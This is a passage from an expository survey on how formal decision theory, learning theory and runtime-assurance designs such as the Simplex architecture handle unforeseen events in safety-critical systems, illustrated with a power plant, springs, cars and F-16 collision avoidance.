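3. People who are unaware of an event are also unaware of being unaware of it.

The standard model cannot meet all three conditions unless everybody is aware of everything. Suppose the plant's operators have never thought of jellyfish. By condition 3, they are unaware of their own unawareness of jellyfish. Applying condition 1 to that unawareness, they do not know the statement "the operators do not know that they are unaware of jellyfish". But by condition 2, this statement is true in every state, and the standard model assumes that people know every statement that is true in every state, such as "the pump is on or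 it is off". So the operators both know and do not know the statement, which is a contradiction.

Dekel and colleagues also considered a weaker assumption about trivial truths, in which people know them only about things they are aware of. This does not help much, because anyone who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The proof depends on two features of the standard model. First, every state is a real possibility in which each statement is either true or false. Second, whether people know a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true, so the model cannot distinguish a convoluted statement about jellyfish from a simple one about the pump if both are true in the same states. Dekel and colleagues suggest giving up the first feature, because the same states have to serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the operators'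 own. They sketch a model with additional "subjective" states in which "jellyfish have blocked the intake" is neither true nor false.

Later work avoided the contradiction in several ways. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) generalises the state space to allow for unawareness among several people. It uses partial descriptions of the world, some finer than others, and people can be aware of the coarse ones without being aware of the fine ones. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) also uses partial descriptions but keeps more of the classical mathematics, and avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening condition 1.

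Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the case against the standard model is weaker than people thought. Some of the model's states represent situations the analyst wants to describe, while others only show what people consider possible, and they argue that the three conditions need to hold only in the first group. With that change, they build a standard model with just three states in which someone is unaware of something.

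They also distinguish several meanings of "aware". In the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did nothing in the night, Inspector Gregory understood what it means for a dog to do nothing but had not paid attention to it. Other people are unaware of something because they lack the concept. A controller that has never considered two familiar faults together is rather like Gregory, while one whose variables cannot distinguish jellyfish from a leak is more like someone who lacks the concept.

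So the 1998 theorem rules out one class of models, and researchers have built others. It does not prove that a formal system can make no allowance for its own omissions. The other models are limited in practice, though, because an analyst must mention jellyfish to write down that the operators are unaware of them. Designers therefore cannot use these models to write down their own omissions, although analysts can write down other people's.

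### When a new possibility comes to mind

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, learn from evidence by a standard rule called conditionalisation. After learning E, the new probability of A should be P(A and E) ÷ P(E). In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) explains that this rule fails for possibilities that were not on the list. Suppose somebody eventually thinks of jellyfish. "Normal" and "leak" already have all the probability, so jellyfish can be added only with probability 0. The top of the fraction is then 0 whatever the evidence, so the probability stays at 0 even if the operators can see the jellyfish.

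The operators therefore have to take some probability from the old entries. Philosophers use the term awareness growth for coming to consider a possibility that was not in one's state space before. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it called Reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. In the plant, "normal" was 999 times as probable as "leak". If the operators give jellyfish a probability of 0.01, "normal" falls to 0.98901 and "leak" to 0.00099, and the ratio is still 999. The rule doesn't determine what probability jellyfish should get.

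*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson) argues that the rule is wrong in general. In its example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning you a surprise birthday party, which you had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and changing the ratio of the two probabilities is not irrational.

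The same thing could happen in the control room. The pressure reading drops and the operators suspect a leak. Then one of them realises that the gauge might be faulty, which nobody had considered. A faulty gauge would explain the low reading in a plant that is running normally, so the probability of normal operation should rise relative to that of a leak.

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could say that the operators first add the new possibility and keep the old ratio, then reconsider the evidence and change the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since no new evidence has arrived. I don't think it matters much whether we count one step or two, because the ratio ends up different either way. A controller that kept its old ratios would still treat the low reading as a sign of a leak. To do better, it would have to work out what the new possibility explains.

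 They conclude that no general rule fixes how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose an approach for people who expect to discover possibilities they have missed. One of their examples is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to try it in every situation on the list, yet reject it because something unlisted could go badly wrong. Steele and Stefánsson represent the unlisted possibilities with a "subjective catch-all" that has its own probability and utility. The policy-maker can base both on experience, such as how often the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were harmful. The decision at the plant has the same structure, since the listed situations favour continuing and the catch-all can reverse the choice.

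They add a principle called Awareness Reflection, under which your probability for something today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have once you are more aware. Suppose the operators think a safety review would leave them with a leak probability of either 0.001 or 0.005, with equal chance. Then they should use 0.003 now. Continuing would be worth 0.997 × 10 − 0.003 × 5,000 = −5.03, so they should shut down before the review. If they ignore the principle, a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets they would accept but that together guarantee a loss. But the principle applies only if the operators can put numbers on their future opinions and trust those opinions, and it makes their guesses consistent without giving them a basis for those guesses.

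Other philosophers doubt that a catch-all can have a sensible probability. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", because we cannot say how well the evidence fits a theory that nobody has formulated. De Canson (*The Nature of Awareness Growth*, 2024) disagrees and defends orthodox Bayesianism, arguing that anyone who can consider "normal or leak" can also consider "neither", which is the catch-all. When the operators think of jellyfish, they divide "neither" into "jellyfish" and "something else still". The probability of jellyfish comes from the probability they had already given to "neither", so it need not start at 0.

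De Canson also argues that we can have evidence about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may be fairly sure it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, though you have no idea what else it could be. Ordinary possibilities can be harder to judge, since you might know exactly what a novel is and still have no idea whether a friend would give you one.

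Steele and Stefánsson object that rationality does not obviously require people to have a catch-all if they don't suspect that their list is incomplete. They also doubt that people can grasp the full set of possibilities that gives "neither" its meaning. This dispute matters less for a power plant than for the theory of rationality, because engineers do suspect that their lists are incomplete, and both sides allow a catch-all in that case. Romanovskiy favours leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite. Operators could then still compare "leak" with "normal", but they could not compare continuing with shutting down, because that calculation needs a value for c.

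### Counting surprises

De Canson's example works because you know something about the friend. Engineers may similarly know how often their plant has surprised them.

Suppose they have logged 1,000 anomalies and sorted them by cause, and 60 of the anomalies have a cause that appears only once in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next anomaly will have a cause not yet in the log is

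(number of causes seen exactly once) ÷ (number of anomalies) = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If you removed one of the 1,000 anomalies at random, its cause would be new to the remaining log only if it were one of the 60. The method works because the next anomaly has almost the same chance of having a new cause.

This is a direct counterexample to the claim that we can learn nothing from numbers about events not on the list. It can also give a rough value for c. If the plant has an anomaly in one hour out of every 1,000, the chance of an anomaly with a new cause in the next hour is 0.06 × 0.001, or about 1 in 17,000. That is just above the threshold of 1 in 20,000, so the plant should shut down.

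But the threshold assumed that every unlisted event would cause a loss of 100,000. If only one in a hundred does, and the others cause no loss, the average loss is 1,000 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 200, so the plant should clearly keep running. The Good-Turing method estimates how often unlisted events happen, but not how much harm they do. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right either, because a plant that is still operating has never had such a catastrophe.

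It also assumes that future anomalies will come from the same process as past ones, which may stop being true when the plant gets new equipment or the sea gets warmer. The estimate depends on how finely the investigators sort the causes. If they put everything odd under "sensor fault", few causes will appear only once and the estimate will be reassuringly low. The log also omits any event that no sensor or person notices.

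### Preparing for the worst

If engineers cannot defend a single value of c, they can use a range. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg found that people prefer to bet on an urn whose mixture of coloured balls they know than on one whose mixture is a mystery. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal theory of such caution in 1989. Their rule uses a set of probability distributions, works out the expected utility of each action under every one of them, and scores the action by the lowest result:

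score of a = minimum, over every distribution P in the set, of the expected utility of a under P

The plant takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the engineers will say only that c lies between 0 and 1 in 1,000. The worst case for continuing is 0.999 × 4.99 − 0.001 × 100,000, or about −95, so the plant shuts down. If they can lower the upper limit to 1 in 50,000, the worst case is about +3 and the plant continues. The engineers no longer need to know c exactly, which is an advantage, but they still need good reason to think it is below 1 in 20,000.

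The rule can lead to more caution than necessary. If c is really one in a million, continuing is worth 4.89 an hour, and engineers who shut the plant down because c might be 1 in 1,000 give up about 43,000 over a year. If they refuse to set any upper limit on c, the plant never runs. The rule can also favor what we would ordinarily call the less cautious option. If shutting down would lose 200,000 in the unlisted case, its worst score is −200, compared with −95 for continuing, so the rule favors keeping the plant running.

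Kay recommends looking for plans that are robust to surprises instead of trying to find the best plan. In engineering this means redundancy, or having more capacity than seems necessary, and modularity, so that one part can fail without bringing down the rest. A second water intake some distance away might cut the loss in the unlisted case from 100,000 to 10,000. The threshold for c would then be about 1 in 2,000, so the engineers could run the plant with much less certainty about c. The second intake would help with jellyfish, ice or an oil spill, but not with a surprise inside the reactor.

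### Every hypothesis at once

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious solution, which puts every hypothesis that a computer program can express on the list from the start. Each program that reproduces the data so far gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and the prediction is a weighted average over all of them. A hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. If it then predicts every observation correctly while the rival gives each one a probability of one half, it catches up after 20 observations. No computable hypothesis starts at zero, so none is stuck there under conditionalisation, as the jellyfish was. Solomonoff also proved that if some program generates the data, the total expected error stays finite, however many predictions are made.

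No computer can carry out the calculation, because it would have to determine which programs ever produce the data, and that would require solving the halting problem. Any practical version has to leave some programs out. The guarantee about total error also allows individual mistakes, and in a reactor one mistake may be enough to cause an accident.

Even an ideal machine would not remove the problem of choosing c. Compare the hypothesis "the plant always runs normally" with "the plant runs normally until the next hour and then melts down". Both fit all the data so far, so their relative weights depend entirely on the lengths of their programs. A probability of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to a difference of about 14 bits, so the plant should shut down if the meltdown program is 10 bits longer and continue if it is 20 bits longer. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and changing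 the language can easily alter them by more than 10 bits, so an arbitrary choice of language replaces the arbitrary choice of c.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with an unfortunate choice of language, an ideal agent may stick to a fixed course of action because it gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure leads to permanent disaster. It never tries anything else, so it never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

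### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is meant to work without a complete description of the world. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can specify one thing and leave everything else open. For example, it might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. For the plant, it might be that the core stays cool after a shutdown, whatever else happens.

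An infra-Bayesian agent scores a plan by its worst expected result, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does. Infra-Bayesianism mainly adds an account of learning. An agent that recalculates the worst case after every observation may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by tracking what the plan would have achieved if the observations had been different. If one of its partial hypotheses is true, under suitable conditions the agent learns to do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even without a correct account of the rest of the world.

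This improves on requiring the list to contain the whole truth. An agent that knows the core will stay cool after a shutdown does not have to imagine jellyfish, ice or anything else that might make continuing dangerous. But the conditions for learning generally exclude traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from, and Thompson's objection was about systems where the first failure is a meltdown. The designers of such a system have to supply a true partial hypothesis in advance. If the reactor has only one water intake and jellyfish have blocked it, the hypothesis that the core stays cool after a shutdown is false, and the guarantee no longer applies.

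## Learning theory: what can be proved beyond the training data

The developers of a learned component supply examples instead of hypotheses about the plant. Learning theory studies what those examples can guarantee.

### The same-distribution assumption

Most machine learning research assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from one fixed distribution, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). Hodge and colleagues call this the "closed-world assumption" and say that developers of autonomous systems often make it.

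Suppose developers test a finished pedestrian detector on 10,000 fresh daytime images, picked at random from the same source as the training images, and it gets 2 percent of them wrong. They can then be 99 percent confident that its error rate on all such images is at most

0.02 + √(ln 100 ÷ (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percent. If they had used the same images to pick the best of a million candidate detectors, ln 100 would become ln 100,000,000 and the limit would be about 5 percent. Nobody has to know anything about pedestrians to do this calculation.

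The guarantee covers many new combinations, since almost every photograph is an arrangement of pixels that the detector has never received before. But it limits only the average error. If one image in 10,000 shows a person carrying a door, the detector could miss every such person and still stay within the limit. The guarantee does not cover night images, which are a new range, because the developers included none in the test. It also does not cover a new kind of event if the source of the test images never produced one.

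### Three measurements of a spring

Suppose engineers hang 0, 0.5 and 1 tonne from a spring, and it stretches by 0, 0.5 and 1 centimetre. The straight line y = x fits all three measurements. So does every curve of the form

y = x + k·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

because the added term is zero at each of the three loads. At 3 tonnes the added term is k × 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 15k. With k = 1, the line predicts a stretch of 3 centimetres and the curve predicts 18, although between 0 and 1 tonne the two never differ by more than 0.05 centimetres.

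More measurements between 0 and 1 tonne would rule out this particular curve, but not every curve like it. Multiplying the added term by a factor that is zero at each new load gives another curve that passes through every measured point and can take any value at 3 tonnes.

A learning program chooses between such curves by its inductive bias, a built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. A program that fits only straight lines will predict 3 centimetres. That prediction is correct if the spring still behaves at 3 tonnes as it did at 1, but not if 3 tonnes bends the steel permanently.

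### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems turn this into a general result about learning algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with eight possible bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Somebody has tasted six of them, and a program must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possibilities: both are, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the program predicts, it will be completely right in one of the four, half right in two, and completely wrong in one. Its average score across the four is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

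The two untasted bowls are new combinations of features the program has met before. It may seem that no program can do better than chance on them. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that, loosely speaking, any algorithm A beats any algorithm B in as many situations as B beats A. This holds even if A uses cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-back data, and B picks the method that does worst.

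However, the average gives all four possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that this assumes the tasted bowls give no information about the others, so the theorem describes a world in which learning is impossible. They argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption. A weaker result holds without it: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, and its users need a reason to think that the bias suits their problem. For the spring, that reason might come from what engineers know about steel.

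Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer a more general reason in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They call data simple if a short computer program can reproduce them. Real data are often simple, whereas random data almost never are, and neural networks tend to be biased towards simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs learned from tables of airline delays and link clicks once the researchers had rearranged the tables as images. Even before training, when their parameters were random, language models assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences.

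This helps explain why one type of learner can succeed at many tasks. It is a weaker reason to trust a learner outside its data, and Goldblum and colleagues treat the two questions separately. The rule "stretch is proportional to load" is simpler than "stretch is proportional to load until the steel gives way", but measurements with light loads fit both equally well.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to any input that is on the list but missing from the training data, so they cover new combinations and new ranges. They don't cover new kinds, because the list of possible inputs is fixed from the start. If the taste depends on salt and nobody recorded the salt, none of the eight descriptions includes it.

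### A bound for a changed world

More is provable when engineers can compare the old conditions with the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, their theorem is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

Suppose the source is daytime images, the target is night images, and the detector's source error is 2 percent. Any two rules that the learning algorithm could have chosen disagree on some percentage of daytime images and some percentage of night images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two percentages for any pair of rules. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5 percent of daytime images and 35 percent of night images, half the divergence is 30 percentage points.

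The best joint error is the lowest sum of daytime and night-time error that any single rule can achieve. If that sum is 4 percent, the detector's error at night is at most 2 + 30 + 4 = 36 percent.

The proof starts from the fact that the detector can be wrong at night only where the best joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most 30 points more often at night than by day, and by day they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The detector's error at night is therefore at most the sum of its daytime error, the 30 points, and the best joint rule's errors by day and at night.

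Engineers can estimate the divergence without labelling any night images, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct labels for the night images. Before sending its cars to a new city, a company can collect images there and label some of them. But for an unprecedented event there is no sample to compare or label, so engineers can't estimate either term.

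Assuming that the best joint error is small can be dangerous. For example, a metal detector at a junction might get 60 percent of its readings from cars and 40 percent from an empty lane. Then a cycle path opens, and a quarter of the "no metal" readings now come from waiting cyclists. The distribution of readings is the same as before, so the divergence is zero, but a controller that treats "no metal" as an empty lane is now wrong 10 percent of the time. The whole increase is in the best joint error, and it can't be detected from unlabelled readings, however many are collected.

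The inequality is true for all three kinds of unprecedented event, but engineers can put numbers into it only where they have sampled the new conditions. It also gives only an upper limit, so the detector might work well at night even if the limit is 36 percent.

### Relations that stay the same

Some methods can correct for certain changes between training and use by assuming that part of the world stays the same. One such assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs may change but each input keeps its correct label, as with the vision system used at night. If night images made up 1 percent of the training data and will make up 50 percent in use, developers can count each one 50 times as heavily. This corrects for a new mixture of familiar conditions, but not for conditions missing from the training data. If those data include no night images, there is nothing to count more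 heavily.

Causal or invariance-based learning looks for relations that hold in several environments. Suppose a component has to predict whether a road is icy. In one city the council puts out warning signs when the road freezes, so the signs predict ice as well as the temperature does. In another city the signs stay out all winter. A program that keeps only the relations common to both cities will use the temperature and ignore the signs, so it can handle a new combination, such as a freezing road with no signs.

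In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen gave a statistical guarantee for a method of this sort. With a confidence the user chooses, such as 95 percent, the method selects only true causes of the outcome. The guarantee requires that the differences between environments never alter how the causes produce the outcome and, in its basic form, that no hidden factor affects both the causes and the outcome. If the environments are too alike, the method may select nothing. For example, if every city put out its signs only when the road froze, the data would give no reason to drop the signs as a predictor.

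Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 to neural networks, which must learn the stable features from raw data such as images. Two years later, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that even in a simple linear setting this method can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. In non-linear settings, it can fail badly when the new environment differs too much from the training ones.

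Even knowing the true cause of an effect may not be enough to predict it outside the range of the data. Engineers who know that the load causes the spring to stretch still cannot predict how far it will stretch at 3 tonnes without also assuming the form of the relation. A new kind of event is even harder to predict, since a stable relation between temperature and ice is no help when the road is slippery with spilt oil.

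### When a system can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

A system that cannot respond correctly to an unfamiliar input might still recognise it as unfamiliar and stop. Developers usually have to train a detector for such inputs on ordinary data alone, since they have no examples of events they failed to foresee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this can work. They count detection as learnable if one algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for every source of unfamiliar data in a stated class.

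One obstacle is overlap, where an ordinary situation and an unforeseen one produce the same input. Suppose a reading of "no metal" can mean an empty lane or a cyclist, and the designers never thought of cyclists. A detector makes the fewest errors by treating the reading as ordinary if cyclists cause one such reading in ten, and by raising the alarm if they cause nine in ten. The training data include no cyclists, so they are identical in both cases, and no algorithm can get both right.

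Detection may be impossible even without overlap. Suppose a plant's recorded temperatures run from 280 to 320 degrees, with none between 301 and 302. The gap may be an accident, or it may be where a certain fault would show up. More readings will make the gaps smaller, but each remaining gap will raise the same question. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard neural networks, if the only assumption is that there is no overlap, detection is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, but even with just 1,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels for each, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possibilities. The guarantee might therefore require more images than anybody could collect.

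Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable under suitable conditions if unfamiliar data always lie at least some minimum distance from the ordinary data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a procedure for this case. In effect, the system accepts an input only if it lies within the minimum distance of some training example. If the distance is 5 degrees, the plant accepts 301.5 and raises the alarm at 340. This detector never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate. If the ordinary data are also confined to a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

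This result suits new ranges best, because their values are by definition far from the ordinary ones. It can also cover a new combination, such as high pressure with low temperature when each is common but the two have never occurred together, if the distance is measured across all the variables jointly. It covers a new kind of event only if the event moves the recorded variables far enough from their ordinary values, and Smith's cyclist does not change the metal reading at all.

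Somebody also has to know the minimum distance and decide how to measure it. Counting changed pixels would be a poor measure, because a passing cloud can change every pixel in an image while a small child at the roadside changes only a few. Fang and colleagues warn that detection may not be learnable when the unfamiliar data closely resemble the ordinary data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorems to a measure of how well a detector ranks inputs by familiarity, and again concludes that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

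### Likelihood, confidence and familiarity

Developers can also fit a density model, which estimates how likely each input is under ordinary conditions, and have the system raise an alarm when the likelihood is low. But the model can assign a high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a control room has 1,000 indicator lights, each green 90 percent of the time and amber otherwise, independently of the rest. The most probable single pattern is all green, but its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. The number of amber lights is almost always between 70 and 130, because vastly more patterns fall in that range. If all 1,000 lights turned green, a sensible operator would suspect that the display had frozen, since no operator would ever have seen that pattern. A perfect density model would still give it the highest score.

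Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model of ordinary data is not enough to estimate the chance that an input is out-of-distribution. That chance also depends on how likely the input would be under a source other than the ordinary one, which the model does not estimate. Suppose ordinary readings follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that 1.5 and −1.5 are equally likely. If a fault shifts the curve up by 2, a reading of 1.5 becomes about 400 times as likely as −1.5. A reading of 1.5 is therefore much stronger evidence of the fault, but the model of ordinary data scores the two readings the same.

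They mainly criticise the common practice of using a classifier's own confidence or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. A program that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has features that separated dogs from cats, because its confidence reflects only which of the two labels fits better. It may be much less confident about a familiar picture containing both a cat and a dog. Its internal features may not help either, because it had no reason to learn the ones that set aeroplanes apart.

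Developers could add a third label, "anything else", but Li and colleagues argue that this works only if the training examples for that label resemble the inputs that appear later. Even unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would not solve the problem. They would remove all uncertainty about the program's parameters but provide no information about aeroplanes.

These arguments show that the usual detectors can fail, but not how often they do. A classifier's confidence may still tend to fall when an input is unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on standard tests because the unfamiliar data in those tests are well separated from the ordinary data. Engineers can check this separation for a test set, but not for an event that nobody has foreseen.

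### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning neglects qualitatively new events because of the way it states its problems. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which the program usually aims for the highest expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1.

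Lehman and colleagues object to several assumptions behind this. The standard theory assumes that a system will be used in the same environment it was trained in. It also divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot can gain a little speed by wearing out its motors and start the next episode as if they were new. The discount factor gives distant losses very little weight. With γ = 0.99 and one step an hour, a loss of 100,000 that is 1,000 hours away counts as only about 4. Training also usually accounts for only one copy of a program at a time, but hundreds of cars running the same program might all fail in the same rare weather.

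Only the assumption of a fixed environment excludes new kinds of event. The other assumptions can make a program fail to account for consequences that its designers foresaw. Researchers have relaxed the fixed environment in many ways, such as by varying the friction or adding noise to the sensors, but someone still has to choose what varies. Such variation prepares a program for new combinations and new ranges of the chosen variables. In meta-learning, a program practises on many tasks so that it can learn another quickly, but the researcher still has to choose the range of tasks.

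Lehman and colleagues contrast the "anticipate-and-train" approach of machine learning with evolution, which they call "diversify-and-filter". Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. Changes in one species create new problems for others, and lineages that cannot cope die out. In the late 1980s, for example, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. They spread rapidly and clogged water intakes, though nothing had prepared their ancestors for North America.

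The mussels are a biased example, because we notice the species that thrive after an accidental journey and not the ones that die in the ballast tank. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution as a whole is robust partly because it can continue after losing almost any species, but the operators of a reactor must not lose the reactor. Filtering is useful for safety only if the failures happen somewhere harmless, such as a simulator. Thompson's complaint applies to the simulator too, since engineers build it from the same incomplete description.

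The proposed remedies are meant to make the simulated world less dependent on its designers. One is artificial life, in which simulated creatures compete and evolve, creating unforeseen problems for one another. Another is programs that keep inventing new tasks as well as solving them. Developers could also train many different solutions to the same ordinary task and discard those that fail on unusual cases. Or they could ask a language model to suggest realistic changes to the environment and write the code for them. Lehman and colleagues admit that training directly on such suggestions is still a form of anticipation. They also say that nobody has yet shown that simulated evolution produces robustness to the unforeseen, so these remain research proposals.

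The main counterargument is that very large models with very broad training may not need any of this. Lehman and colleagues accept much of it, saying that such training already covers a large range of useful behaviour and that a model may learn from human writing how people reason about the unknown. They reply that large models still fail in surprising ways, for example when users find new tricks to get round their restrictions, and that reasoning can leave out unknown possibilities. But they also say that these failures keep changing, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have since strengthened the case for scale, at least for new combinations.

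Their argument from the formal assumptions is also weaker than it may seem. A theorem that assumes a fixed environment gives no guarantee when the environment changes, but it doesn't follow that the trained system will fail. Broad training can also turn what would have been a new kind of event into a new combination of familiar elements. Jellyfish in the cooling water are a new kind of event for a controller whose only categories are "normal" and "leak", but they may be only a new combination for a model trained on text about jellyfish blocking other intakes. The model would still need a camera at the intake, or another source of information, to distinguish jellyfish from a leak.

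## Rule-based and hybrid safety designs: how they work and what their proofs assume

The power plant might not need a camera at its intake, because its controller can shut the plant down without distinguishing jellyfish from a leak. Either would make the coolant hotter. The recorded temperatures ran from 280 to 320 degrees, so engineers could write a rule that shuts the plant down at 330. The rule would cover jellyfish, ice, a stuck valve and causes nobody has thought of, provided they heat the coolant and leave enough time to respond.

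### Reacting to a consequence

US Air Force F-16s carry a system of this sort, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up, and hands control back once the flight path is clear of the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. The system did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious, and it would have made the same manoeuvre for a pilot who was disoriented or had misread the altimeter.

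Thompson argued that a specification has to anticipate every situation, but designers of these rules only have to anticipate a harm and find a way to measure how close it is. An aircraft might fly towards the ground for many reasons, but all of them reduce its height. Similarly, an event of a kind that is new to a controller that diagnoses faults may still trigger a rule that reacts to heat, because the rule only requires a high temperature.

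Someone still has to think of the harm in advance, though. The temperature rule does nothing about a crack that lets radioactive water escape while the coolant stays at 300 degrees.

### From a limit to an envelope

A simple limit can also take effect too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. The car is still within the limit because it has not hit the wall, but it cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. A safety envelope is a safe set, and such sets are forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside one stays inside it.

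Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Half a second passes before the brakes take hold, and they then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres

At speed v, the car is inside the envelope if its gap to the obstacle is at least 0.5v + v²/12. At 10 metres per second, that is about 13.3 metres. The envelope depends on the brakes as well as the road, so a lorry in the same place at the same speed might be outside its own envelope.

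### The Simplex architecture

An envelope lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others described in 1998. Sha later summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex is the standard example of a hybrid architecture, in which fixed rules check or override a learned or otherwise unverified controller.

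In the Simplex design, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback, and a decision module switches between the two. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lets the module accept a command only if the system will still be in a recoverable state when the next decision is due. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from there.

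Suppose the car's module makes a decision every tenth of a second. The car is 46 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second when the neural network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the car followed that command, a tenth of a second later the gap would be 43.99 metres and the stopping distance 44.10, so the module rejects the command and brakes. The car stops with nearly 3 metres to spare. If the command had been to hold speed, the gap would have been 44.0 metres and the stopping distance 43.3, so the module would have accepted it.

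The proof works one step at a time. If the car starts in a recoverable state, every accepted command leads to another recoverable state, and every rejected command leaves the simple controller in charge of a car it can stop. The proof does not depend on how the neural network works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore update the advanced controller without repeating the safety verification.

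This is valuable because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. To show with 95 percent confidence that a neural network fails no more often than that, engineers would need to test it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for about 340,000 years.

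Verifying the fallback in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system runs. In the car, the fallback would produce a complete plan each time, such as "hold speed for a tenth of a second, then brake to a halt". The module would simulate the plan, store it if it ended safely, and otherwise carry out the last plan that passed. The method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

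### Runtime assurance for aircraft

Runtime assurance is the broader name for designs in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller during operation. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, a component from a car maker, or a human pilot. The main standard for aircraft is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the international standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for drones.

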